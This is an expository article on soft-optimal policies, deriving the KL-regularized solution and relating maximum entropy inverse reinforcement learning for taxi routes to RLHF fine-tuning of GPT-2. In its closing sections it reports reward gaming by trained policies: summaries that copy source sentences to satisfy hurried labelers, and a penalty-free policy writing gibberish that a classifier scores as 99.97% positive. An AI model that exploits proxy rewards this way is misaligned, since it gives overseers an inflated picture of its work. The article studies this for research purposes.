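# Soft-optimal policies in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and KL-regularized language model alignment

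## The formula and the terms needed to read it

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with choosing actions so as to earn reward, where a reward is a number that scores an outcome. In the textbook version of the problem, the best behavior is to take the highest-scoring action every time. Many methods change the problem slightly: they subtract a penalty for departing from some default way of behaving. The best behavior is then random, in a precise way. Each option gets a probability proportional to its probability under the default times the exponential of its reward:

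π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In this formula, x is a situation, y is one of the options open in it, and r(x,y) is the reward of that option. The reference policy, π_ref, is the default. The temperature β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and the partition function Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The distribution on the left, π*, is the soft-optimal policy.

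Two research areas rely on this formula. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning starts from behavior, such as the routes drivers take, and looks for rewards that would make that behavior soft-optimal. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, start from a reward that stands in for human preferences and train the model to earn more of it without drifting far from where it started. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, treat both as cases of one kind of model. Because the formula ties a policy to a reward, one can also compare a trained language model with its reference and infer the reward for which the model would be soft-optimal. How far that inference can be trusted depends on what the symbols mean and which of them are known.

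### Policies, rewards and the penalty

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy because, given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The algebra is simplest if we instead treat a whole response as a single action. Then x is the prompt, y is the complete response, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes exactly y in response to x.

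The reward function r assigns a number to every pair of prompt and response. The derivation is the same whether r is the output of a scoring network, the result of an automatic checker or an unknown quantity to be inferred.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the policy and the reference:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

All logarithms are natural. The log-ratio, the quantity inside the sum, is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's probability. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise (Gibbs' inequality). It is also asymmetric. A policy that always gives one response, to which the reference assigned probability 1/8, has a divergence of ln 8, about 2.08. If the reference had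 assigned that response probability zero, the divergence would be infinite. Dropping responses that the reference favors raises the divergence much less.

Putting reward and penalty together gives the objective, which the policy should make as large as possible:

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. The temperature β acts as an exchange rate between reward and divergence. Only the ratio r/β matters to the solution, so one could set β to 1 and rescale the rewards. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, make this point and keep the temperature anyway, partly so that readers can check the units.

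Papers differ in what they use as the reference. Schulman and colleagues leave it open. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the language model after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on good example answers. They penalize departures from this reference because the learned reward is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, and because without a penalty the model can collapse onto a few high-reward answers. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, uses the saved copy of the model that generated the training data. The mathematics is the same in each case, but a reward calculated from the policy is relative to the reference used in training.

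### Deriving the soft-optimal policy

The derivation is short. It rewrites the objective so that the answer becomes obvious. Start by defining π* by the formula at the top, with

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

The sum Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference. It depends on the prompt, the reward, the reference and the temperature, but not on the policy π being chosen.

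Next, take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

(Direct preference optimization builds its training method on this line.) Now substitute this expression for r in the objective. The penalty is β times the average of log(π/π_ref), so the reference probabilities cancel:

J(π) = E_π[ β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z − β log(π/π_ref) ] = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

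The term β log Z(x) does not depend on π, so the policy affects the objective only through its divergence from π*. By Gibbs' inequality, this divergence is zero when π = π* and positive for every other policy. So π* is the unique optimal policy, and the maximum value of the objective is β log Z(x). Schulman and colleagues derive the result this way for a single choice, and Rafailov and colleagues follow the same steps for prompts and responses.

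The rewritten objective shows that any other policy π scores exactly β KL(π ‖ π*) below π*. If a neural network cannot represent π* exactly, maximizing the objective means finding the policy it can represent with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). That network's log-ratios, multiplied by β, need not equal the reward up to a constant, because the formula describes only π*.

Any response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under π*, however high its reward, so π* contains no information about that response's reward.

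### An example with four responses

Suppose a language has two tokens, a and b, and every response to a certain prompt is two tokens long. The four possible responses are aa, ab, ba and bb. The reference policy gives aa the highest probability. The reward is ln 9 (about 2.197) for bb and zero for the others. Let β = 1, so that the exponential of the reward is 9 for bb and 1 for the others.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Soft-optimal probability | Soft-optimal probability with a uniform reference |
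|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/12 |
| ab | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1/12 |
| ba | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 1/12 |
| bb | 0.125 | ln 9 | 1.125 | 0.5625 | 9/12 |

The fourth column adds up to 2, so Z = 2, and dividing by 2 gives π*. The probability of bb rises from 0.125 to 0.5625. The other three responses have the same reward, so their probabilities all fall by the same factor of one half and keep their reference proportions. For example, aa is still four times as likely as ba.

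In this example, the soft-optimal policy has a higher average reward minus penalty than either leaving the reference unchanged or always giving the best response, bb. The unchanged reference has no penalty and an average reward of 0.125 × ln 9, so it scores 0.275. Always answering bb gets the full reward of 2.197, but the penalty is ln 8 = 2.079, so it scores only 0.118, less than the unchanged reference. The soft-optimal policy has an average reward of 1.236 and a penalty of 0.543, so it scores 0.693, which is ln 2, or β log Z, as the derivation requires.

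Lowering the temperature β from 2 to 0.5 raises the probability of bb from 0.3 to 0.92. π* approaches the reference as β grows, and the probability of bb approaches 1 as β shrinks toward zero. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-based training, call this second limit "preference collapse" because the policy becomes deterministic and minority preferences disappear from its output.

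Computing Z exactly is easy with four responses but infeasible with real text, where a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^470 responses of length 100. Zhang shows that averaging exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference gives an unbiased estimate of Z, but that using the logarithm of this estimate to calculate β log Z gives a value that is too low on average. The smaller β is, the more the estimate depends on rare responses with high rewards. In the example, four draws from the reference all miss bb with probability 0.875^4, or about 59%, and the estimate of Z is then 1, while the true value is 2. These problems make methods that avoid computing Z attractive.

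### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

The older literature on control and inverse reinforcement learning usually has no reference policy. It rewards randomness directly, by adding a bonus of β times the policy's entropy:

H(π) = −Σ_y π(y|x) log π(y|x)

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero if one option has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log n, if all n options are equally likely.

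An entropy bonus is a KL penalty in disguise. Let the reference be uniform, with probability 1/n for each option. Then log(π/π_ref) = log π + log n, and averaging over π gives

KL(π ‖ uniform) = log n − H(π)

Subtracting β times this divergence is the same as adding β H(π) and subtracting the constant β log n. The constant does not affect which policy is best, so the last column of the table (1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 9/12) maximizes the entropy version of the objective for the four responses. The three unrewarded responses have equal probabilities because this version lacks the reference's preference for aa.

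The conversion also works for a reference that is not uniform. Split the log-ratio into its two halves:

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ r + β log π_ref ] + β H(π)

A KL penalty with reward r is equivalent to an entropy bonus with reward r + β log π_ref. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, therefore assumes a uniform prior over actions without loss of generality, since the reward can absorb any other prior. Dai and Du note that, for distributions in general, writing a base distribution separately adds no flexibility but is convenient if a good base is available.

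The choice between the two versions matters a great deal, though, to anyone who wants to infer a reward. In the example, the modified rewards r + log π_ref are −0.69, −1.39, −2.08 and 0.12. With a uniform reference, they produce exactly the same policy as the original rewards of 0, 0, 0 and ln 9 do with the original reference. Someone who saw only the probabilities 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.5625, and assumed an entropy bonus, would conclude that aa is worth 1.39 more than ba. In fact aa and ba have the same reward under the rewards that generated the policy, and the difference of 1.39 comes entirely from the reference.

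The exponential form is little help in working out why a designer added the bonus, because different motivations lead to the same formula. Dai and Du list six such motivations from the literature, including exploration, robustness to noisy value estimates, and smoothing the maximum so that it is easier to optimize.

### Choosing step by step

Most problems in reinforcement learning involve a series of choices. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action, receives a reward r(s, action) and arrives in a new state s′. The immediate reward is a poor guide to choosing an action, because an action that earns nothing now may lead to rewards later. The formula still holds at every step if we replace the immediate reward with a measure that includes future rewards.

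That measure is the soft Q-value, the best attainable regularized future reward after taking a given action in a given state. "Regularized" means that the penalties for departing from the reference in later steps come off the total. The soft value V is the corresponding quantity for a state before the action. If actions have predictable results and the future is not discounted, the two satisfy

Q(s, action) = r(s, action) + V(s′)

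V(s) = β log Σ_action π_ref(action|s) exp( Q(s, action)/β )

with V equal to zero once the process has ended. Each state poses the same problem as the single choice above, with Q in the place of r and V in the place of β log Z. One solves for the last step first and works backward. The resulting policy is

π*(action|s) = π_ref(action|s) exp( (Q(s, action) − V(s))/β )

The advantage is the difference A = Q − V. Rearranging the last equation gives the advantage as β times the log-ratio. An action therefore keeps its reference probability if its advantage is zero, becomes more likely if its advantage is positive, and becomes less likely if its advantage is negative.

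The soft value V lies between the average Q-value under the reference, which it approaches as β grows, and the highest Q-value, which it approaches as β goes to zero. The highest Q-value is the value in ordinary reinforcement learning. V is called "soft" because of this behavior, and Levine describes it as a maximum that is hard when the Q-values are large and soft when they are small.

Papers define Q differently, which causes confusion. Schulman and colleagues leave the current step's penalty out of Q, as the equations above do. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses the entropy version and adds β log π_ref to the reward, so its Q-value equals the one above plus β log π_ref(action|s). Since the logarithm of a probability is never positive, this Q-value is smaller, or equal if the reference policy gives the action probability 1. The soft value and the policy are the same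 under both definitions, but Q − V in *From r to Q* equals β log π* instead of β log(π*/π_ref), so it is not the advantage in the sense used above.

### Text as a sequence of choices

Text generation fits this scheme. *From r to Q* defines the state as the prompt followed by all the tokens so far, and the action as the next token. The new state is the old text with that token appended, so the transition is deterministic. The process stops at an end-of-text marker. In the usual training set-up, the reward for the response comes with the last token, and the reward for every earlier token is zero.

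The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. When the reward comes only at the end, the soft value of a prefix is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over completions sampled from the reference. Zhang proves this for text generation with deterministic transitions.

For the four responses (all two tokens long, so no marker is needed), the reference starts with a three times in four. After a first a it continues with a two times in three, and after a first b the next token is a coin flip. Working backward gives these values:

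| Text so far | Next token | Reference | Q | V | Advantage | Soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | a | 3/4 | 0 | ln 2 | −ln 2 | 3/8 |
| nothing | b | 1/4 | ln 5 | ln 2 | ln 2.5 | 5/8 |
| a | a | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| a | b | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| b | a | 1/2 | 0 | ln 5 | −ln 5 | 1/10 |
| b | b | 1/2 | ln 9 | ln 5 | ln 1.8 | 9/10 |

After a first b, the exponential of the reward is 1 or 9 with equal probability. Its average is 5, so the soft value there is ln 5. The probabilities along the path to bb multiply to 5/8 × 9/10 = 0.5625, the same as before. The two advantages on that path add up to ln 4.5, which is the reward, ln 9, minus the soft value of the empty text, ln 2.

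The opening b earns no reward but has a positive advantage, because bb is still possible after it. At each token, the advantage equals the reward plus the change in soft value. Adding this change is a form of reward shaping, an adjustment to the reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Token log-ratios therefore combine the reward for the current token with the prospects for the rest of the text, and reading them as rewards confuses the two.

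The example also shows why the Q-value has to be the soft one. Putting other quantities into the exponential for the first token, and treating the second token correctly, gives different answers for bb:

- The immediate reward is zero for both opening tokens, so the first step stays at the reference and bb gets 0.225.
- The average reward that the reference would go on to earn is 0 after a and half of ln 9 after b. That gives 0.45.
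- The ordinary optimal value, which ignores penalties still to come, is ln 9 after b. That gives 0.675.

Only the soft Q-value gives 0.5625. Zhang draws the same distinctions in general, noting that exponentiating the reference's average value is a valid way to improve a policy by one step, but that its target differs from the soft-optimal policy for the whole response.

### From comparisons to rewards: the Bradley-Terry model

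Rewards for text rarely come ready-made. People find it hard to give a response a consistent score and much easier to say which of two responses they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model turns such comparisons into scores. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had already used the idea for tournament results in the 1920s, and the Elo ratings of chess players are the same model on a different scale. It sets the chance that someone prefers y₁ to y₂ at

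P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a probability. A difference of zero gives one half, and a large positive difference gives nearly one. In the example, a person who follows the model prefers bb to aa with probability 9/10, since the odds are exp(ln 9), or nine to one. The same person is indifferent between aa and ab.

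Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the observed judgments most likely. This works because people are inconsistent. If bb wins nine comparisons in ten, the fitted reward gap is ln 9. If it won every comparison, no finite gap would maximize the likelihood. The model is the soft-optimal formula applied to the person judging, with two options, a uniform reference and a temperature of 1.

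Comparisons fix only the differences between rewards, so the zero point is free. Adding 5 to the reward of all four responses would change neither the preference probabilities nor π*, since Z would grow by the factor exp(5). Scores for responses to different prompts are therefore not comparable on this evidence alone. The model does fix the scale, since doubling the rewards would raise the chance of preferring bb to aa from 0.9 to 81/82. Raheja and Pochhi are therefore not quite right to say that the dependence on differences makes the reward "scale-free".

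Real judgments break the model's assumptions, as Raheja and Pochhi point out. A single score per response implies a consistent ranking, but people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison. People also disagree with each other. If half of them always prefer A to B and the other half always prefer B to A, the comparisons split evenly and the fitted rewards are equal, as they would be if everyone were indifferent. Collecting more comparisons of this kind would not distinguish the two cases.

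For text, the model has a token-level version, in which a response's score is the sum of its token rewards. Comparisons between whole responses leave even more undetermined in this version, because different token rewards can add up to the same score. Suppose the opening b earned ln 3, a second b earned another ln 3, and an a after the opening b earned −ln 3. The totals would still be 0 for ba and ln 9 for bb, so every comparison between whole responses would have the same odds as when the last token earned the entire ln 9.

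## Inferring taxi drivers' preferences from their routes

Behavior, like comparisons between responses, is evidence about a reward, and it leaves the reward just as underdetermined. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied inverse reinforcement learning to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. A driver with a passenger picks a route by trading off time, safety, stress and fuel, but a GPS trace shows only the roads taken.

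### Many rewards explain the same routes

Ziebart and colleagues describe a route ζ by its feature counts f(ζ), such as miles of interstate, miles of local road and number of left turns. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these counts, θ·f(ζ), and the task is to find the weights θ.

Requiring the observed routes to be optimal does little to determine the weights. If every weight is zero, for example, all routes tie and are therefore optimal. Real drivers also don't always take optimal routes, because they make mistakes and care about things the features leave out. An earlier method, maximum margin planning, looks for weights under which each observed route scores higher than every alternative by a clear margin. It works poorly when no such weights exist.

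Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had proposed a weaker requirement in 2004, that the learned behavior have the same average feature counts as the observed behavior. Because the reward is a weighted sum of these counts, matching their averages also matches the average reward under the drivers' true weights, whatever those are. This is a strong guarantee for imitating the drivers but less useful for learning their reward, since it holds even if nobody finds the true weights. Matching the averages doesn't determine the behavior either, because many distributions over routes have the same averages.

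### The least committed distribution

Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the observed averages. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes set out in 1957. If two routes have identical feature counts, the averages carry no information about how drivers divide their trips between them, and any uneven split would be a guess. The maximum entropy distribution splits the trips evenly.

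For a road network, where each turn has a predictable result, the distribution has the form

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

This is the soft-optimal formula with a whole route as the single choice, θ·f(ζ) as the reward, β = 1 and no reference probabilities. The soft-optimal distribution maximizes the average of θ·f plus the entropy. All distributions that match the observed averages have the same average of θ·f, so if the soft-optimal distribution is one of them, it has the highest entropy among them. The remaining step is to find weights θ for which it matches those averages.

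The exponential comes from matching the averages and adding no further preference, not from assuming that drivers weigh up routes by exponentiating a reward. Whether it describes drivers well is an empirical question.

### Fitting the weights

The weights that match the averages are also the weights that make the observed routes most likely. Write f̃ for the average feature counts of the observed routes. The average log-likelihood of those routes is

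L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

The derivative of log Z(θ) with respect to the weights is the average feature count under the model, so the gradient is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − E_θ[f]

or observed counts minus expected counts. If drivers use more interstate than the model predicts, the weight on interstate miles goes up. At the maximum the two sides are equal, which is the matching requirement again. The log-likelihood has no misleading local peaks when outcomes are predictable, so following the gradient uphill leads to the best fit.

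Take two routes between the same two points. Route A has 3 miles of interstate and 1 mile of local road, and route B has 2 miles of local road. Drivers choose A in eight trips out of ten. With both weights at zero, the model splits the trips evenly. One update with a step size of 0.4 goes as follows:

| | Interstate miles | Local miles |
|---|---|---|
| Observed average | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Expected with zero weights | 1.5 | 1.5 |
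| Gradient | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Weights after the update | 0.36 | −0.12 |
| Expected with the new weights | 2.31 | 1.23 |

The new weights give A a reward of 0.96 and B a reward of −0.24. The gap of 1.2 raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.77. Further updates would stop at a gap of ln 4, about 1.39, where the probability of A is exactly 0.8.

Many pairs of weights produce that gap, including 0.462 per interstate mile with zero per local mile, and zero per interstate mile with −1.386 per local mile. The first pair means that drivers like interstates, and the second that they dislike local roads. Trips between these two points can't distinguish these explanations. Trips elsewhere with other mixes of road can, so it helps that Ziebart and colleagues fit a single set of weights to trips with many different destinations.

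A real road network has too many routes to list, so the algorithm computes the expected feature counts in two passes. The backward pass starts at the destination and computes, for each road segment, the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways of finishing the trip from there. The logarithm of this sum is the soft value V. The probability of a turn is the share of the sum that comes from routes taking that turn. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each segment. Multiplying each segment's expected visits by its features and summing over segments gives the expected feature counts.

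### The taxi experiment

The data covered more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks. Ziebart and colleagues matched the GPS traces to a map with over 300,000 road segments and split the traces into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403. They used 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn.

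Each model had to predict the route of a test trip from its start and end. The simplest baseline predicted the fastest route from road speeds and learned nothing from the drivers. Another baseline was maximum margin planning. A third, the action-based model, learns weights but makes each turn's probability proportional to exp(Q*), where Q* is the ordinary optimal value after the turn, so it considers only the best continuation. Ziebart and colleagues tested this model twice, once with its most probable route and once with the highest-reward route under its weights.

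| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that maximum entropy's lead is statistically significant on every measure. Its lead over the fastest route is large, at nearly ten percentage points in trips at least 90% matched. Its lead over the best action-based result is smaller, at about one percentage point in distance matched and two in trips at least 90% matched. The difference in log-probability is 1.06, so the maximum entropy model gives a typical route almost three times the probability that the action-based model does.

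The 78.79% figure is the average share of a route's distance that the model predicted correctly. The model got at least 90% of the route right in only 53% of trips. Later accounts sometimes overstate these results. For example, Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that the model correctly predicted nearly 80% of held-out paths.

A three-route example in the paper shows how the action-based model goes wrong. One turn at the first fork leads straight to the destination, and the other leads to a second fork, where the road splits into two routes. If all three routes have the same reward, the maximum entropy model gives each a probability of one third. The action-based model gives equal probability to the two turns at each fork, so the direct route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Both turns at the first fork have the same ordinary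 Q-value, but the soft Q-value of the second turn is higher by ln 2 because it leads to two routes instead of one.

This advantage nearly disappeared in a much larger Google study, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which compared the same families of models on a group of metropolitan areas and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driven route perfectly. With rewards linear in the features, maximum entropy and the action-based model both predicted 45.2% of car trips correctly, compared with 42.7% for a hand-designed mix of travel time and penalties. Replacing the linear reward with a neural network plus a sparse linear term raised the two models' accuracy by about five percentage points, to 50.1% and 49.9% respectively.

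Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that only the ratio of reward to temperature affects choices. The weights from the taxi data therefore have no natural unit. Ziebart and colleagues express them in seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. They also find a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which counts against routes made of many short roads.

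In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) use the same model to predict a driver's next turn and final destination as well as the route. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a destination after a drive from point A to point B is proportional to its prior probability times exp(V(B) − V(A)), where V is the soft value for that destination. A destination becomes more likely if the drive so far has made it easier to reach. V(A) is the logarithm of the partition function, and leaving it out causes errors. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) use the maximum entropy model to infer the goal behind a single demonstration. They prove that an existing method, forward-backward representations, systematically misidentifies the demonstrator's policy because it omits this term.

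All of the taxi figures measure prediction on the road network where the drivers were already driving, so they are weaker evidence about preferences than they may seem. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of models of travel behavior, warns that a reward that reproduces current routes may not predict what drivers would do after a new toll or a road closure.

### When actions have random results

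Ziebart and colleagues modeled the road network as deterministic, so a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. In other problems, an action may only change the probabilities of what happens next. The 2008 paper handled such cases with an approximation that multiplies exp(reward) by the probability of the random outcomes along each path. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) replaced this approximation.

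The approximation wrongly treats luck as partly under the agent's control. A high-reward path gets extra probability even if its reward is high only by chance, so the model predicts that agents will pursue unlikely good outcomes and infers the wrong reward from agents who don't. In the causal version, each action depends only on what the agent knows when acting, not on outcomes that haven't happened yet.

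The method now maximizes causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty of each action given the states and actions so far. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits the entropy of a whole trajectory into the causal entropy and the entropy of the state transitions. Maximizing the total would favor an action merely because its results are unpredictable.

Maximizing the causal entropy subject to the same matching requirement gives the same backward recursion as for text, but without reference probabilities and with an average, written E, over the possible next states s′:

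Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = β log Σ_a exp( Q(s, a)/β )

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β )

The 2010 paper sets β to 1. The older approximation uses β log E[exp(V(s′)/β)], while the causal version uses E[V(s′)]. The two are equal when only one next state is possible. The gradient is still observed minus expected feature counts. The causal distribution also has the smallest worst-case log-loss, over behaviors that match the feature averages, of all predictors that use only the past.

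In a simulated chase among three agents on a four-by-four grid, where moves sometimes failed, the causal model consistently predicted actions better than the older approach. The simulated agents followed ordinary optimal policies with randomly drawn planning horizons, so the data did not come from the model under test. In another simulation, Ziebart and colleagues learned a cost function from five imperfect attempts to hover a helicopter. The optimal controller for the learned cost did at least as well on the true cost as the demonstrations. This result depends on the cost being quadratic, but it shows that a controller optimized for an inferred cost can outperform the demonstrations used to infer it.

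### No reference policy

Neither version contains a reference policy. For a single choice, this is equivalent to using a uniform reference policy, so differences in reward must explain any departure from an even split among the options.

A default that the model leaves out therefore ends up in the inferred reward, as it did with the four two-token responses. If habit or a dispatcher's directions put indifferent drivers on route A of the two-route example four times in five, the fit will still report that A is worth ln 4 more than B, and route data alone cannot reveal the mistake. (A language model before preference training is a default that researchers can look up.)

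For a whole trip, the even split is across routes rather than turns. In the three-route example with equal rewards, the turn that leads to two of the routes has a probability of two thirds. A reference policy that chose evenly at every fork would instead give the routes 50%, 25% and 25%, as the action-based model does. If every intersection had n exits, such a reference would multiply a route's probability by 1/n at each one. This has the same effect as a fixed penalty of β log n per segment. The learned penalty of 1.4 seconds per segment could therefore reflect a dislike of intersections, a default of choosing evenly among exits, or both.

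The taxi experiment also had a different sort of default, a fixed class of reasonably good routes. Ziebart and colleagues compared each observed route only with routes in this class, to save computation and limit loops. Routes outside the class had probability zero regardless of the weights.

### The economists' version

Economists had derived the same choice rule from different assumptions. Dynamic discrete choice models, which go back to John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, assume that people always take the best action available. Each action has a reward r(s, a) plus a shock that only the person knows, such as news of roadworks on one route. The person takes the action with the largest Q-value plus shock, and the choice looks random only because the researcher can't see the shocks.

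If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and scale β, the probability of choosing an action is exp((Q − V)/β), where Q and V are the same as in the causal model. Kang (2026) proves this in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* and concludes that the two models can't be distinguished using any record of states and actions.

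In the economists' version, entropy is a by-product. People who choose an unpopular action usually have a strong private reason, and the average shock behind a chosen action is −β log π(a|s). In the two-route example with β = 1, the fifth of drivers who take route B have an average shock of ln 5, or 1.61, and those who take A have an average shock of 0.22. Route A's reward is 1.39 higher, so the average sum of reward and shock is the same for both groups. Averaged over all drivers, the shock equals the entropy of the choice. Rawat and Rust therefore interpret the entropy bonus as the expected part of the reward that the researcher cannot observe, and they question why anyone would value randomness for its own sake.

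Economists and inverse reinforcement learning researchers differ more in what they want from the reward. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) treats the two fields' models as a single estimation problem and explains this difference. Economists want the exact reward so that they can predict how people would respond to a change such as a new coupon. To get it, they make the strong assumption that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. Inverse reinforcement learning researchers usually settle for a set of rewards compatible with the data. The paper's method combines the likelihood of the observed choices with a penalty for violating the equations that link Q, r and V, and it needs no separate estimate of how states change. In simulations of the bus-engine problem, it matched or beat existing methods.

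The anchor matters because without one, as van der Laan and colleagues show, the logarithm of the drivers' own choice probabilities is a reward that explains their choices perfectly.

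## Fine-tuning a language model with a penalty for drift

Researchers can save a copy of a language model before they fine-tune it, whereas they have no record of the routes Pittsburgh's taxi drivers would take if they had no preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the saved model as the reference in their training objective, with a penalty for drifting away from it. They took the penalty from research by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. Their work at OpenAI is an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of training chatbots on human preferences.

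### The training pipeline

The reference was a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Ziegler and colleagues trained it on four tasks. Two were to continue a book excerpt for 24 tokens, one in a happy style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

In the simplest version of the pipeline, the reference model generated four responses to each prompt, and a paid labeler picked the best. A second copy of the network, the reward model, was then trained to predict these picks by scoring the responses. It used the Bradley-Terry model with four options instead of two, in which the probability of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its score. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the reference model.

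A third copy, the policy, then wrote two million responses and learned from their scores by proximal policy optimization (PPO). This policy-gradient algorithm makes responses more likely if they score better than expected and less likely if they score worse, in small steps. The score was

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The average of R over the policy's own responses is the objective J from the first section. At the soft-optimal policy, R equals β log Z(x) for every response to a prompt. In the four-response example with β = 1, R is ln 9 − ln 4.5 = ln 2 for bb and 0 − ln 0.5 = ln 2 for aa. No response scores higher than another, so PPO has nothing left to reinforce. Tan and Hong (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that the form of the optimum follows from the objective and doesn't depend on the algorithm.

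Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses varied, and close to the text on which the reward model is accurate. In the style tasks it also defines part of the goal. Labelers judged only the style, so the learned reward did not fully describe what the researchers wanted, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### What the labelers rewarded

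The style tasks needed few labels. After 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model to the reference on 88% of excerpts when judging happiness and 86% when judging descriptiveness, and using 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues used up to 60,000 labels. They kept collecting labels on the policy's output as the policy changed, and retrained the reward model 19 times, so the final policy had trained on a series of rewards instead of one. Labelers preferred it to the reference for 96% of Reddit posts and 91% of news articles.

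Labelers also preferred these summaries to ones written by people, for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, which Ziegler and colleagues found worrying. The model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Labelers liked its summaries slightly less than those of a baseline that copied the first three sentences. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and labelers in a hurry could easily check for it. The reward model had probably learned what the labelers checked, which differed from what the researchers meant by a good summary.

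### Changing and removing the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit. These are weak penalties for a reward with variance 1. If a response scores one standard deviation higher than another, the formula multiplies its probability relative to the other by exp(10), about 22,000, at β = 0.1, and by about 3 × 10^14 at β = 0.03.

For the style tasks, they adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence of 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for happiness and 6 nats for descriptiveness. β rose by up to 2% per update when the divergence was too high and fell when it was too low. They did this because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. If those runs had all reached the optimum for the same reward, their divergences would have been the same.

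One experiment compared trained policies directly with the formula. The reward was a known function, the score of a classifier that predicts whether a product review is positive, so Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum by sampling many continuations from a smaller reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). Policies with a higher divergence got more reward and produced less natural text. After two million episodes, the trained policies' reward was still clearly below the best possible at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. The sampling estimate fails at high divergences. At 10 nats, a typical response from the optimal policy is about 22,000 times as likely under that policy as under the reference, so samples from the reference rarely include one.

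Without any penalty, the policy wrote the same gibberish for different prompts: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this text 99.97% positive.

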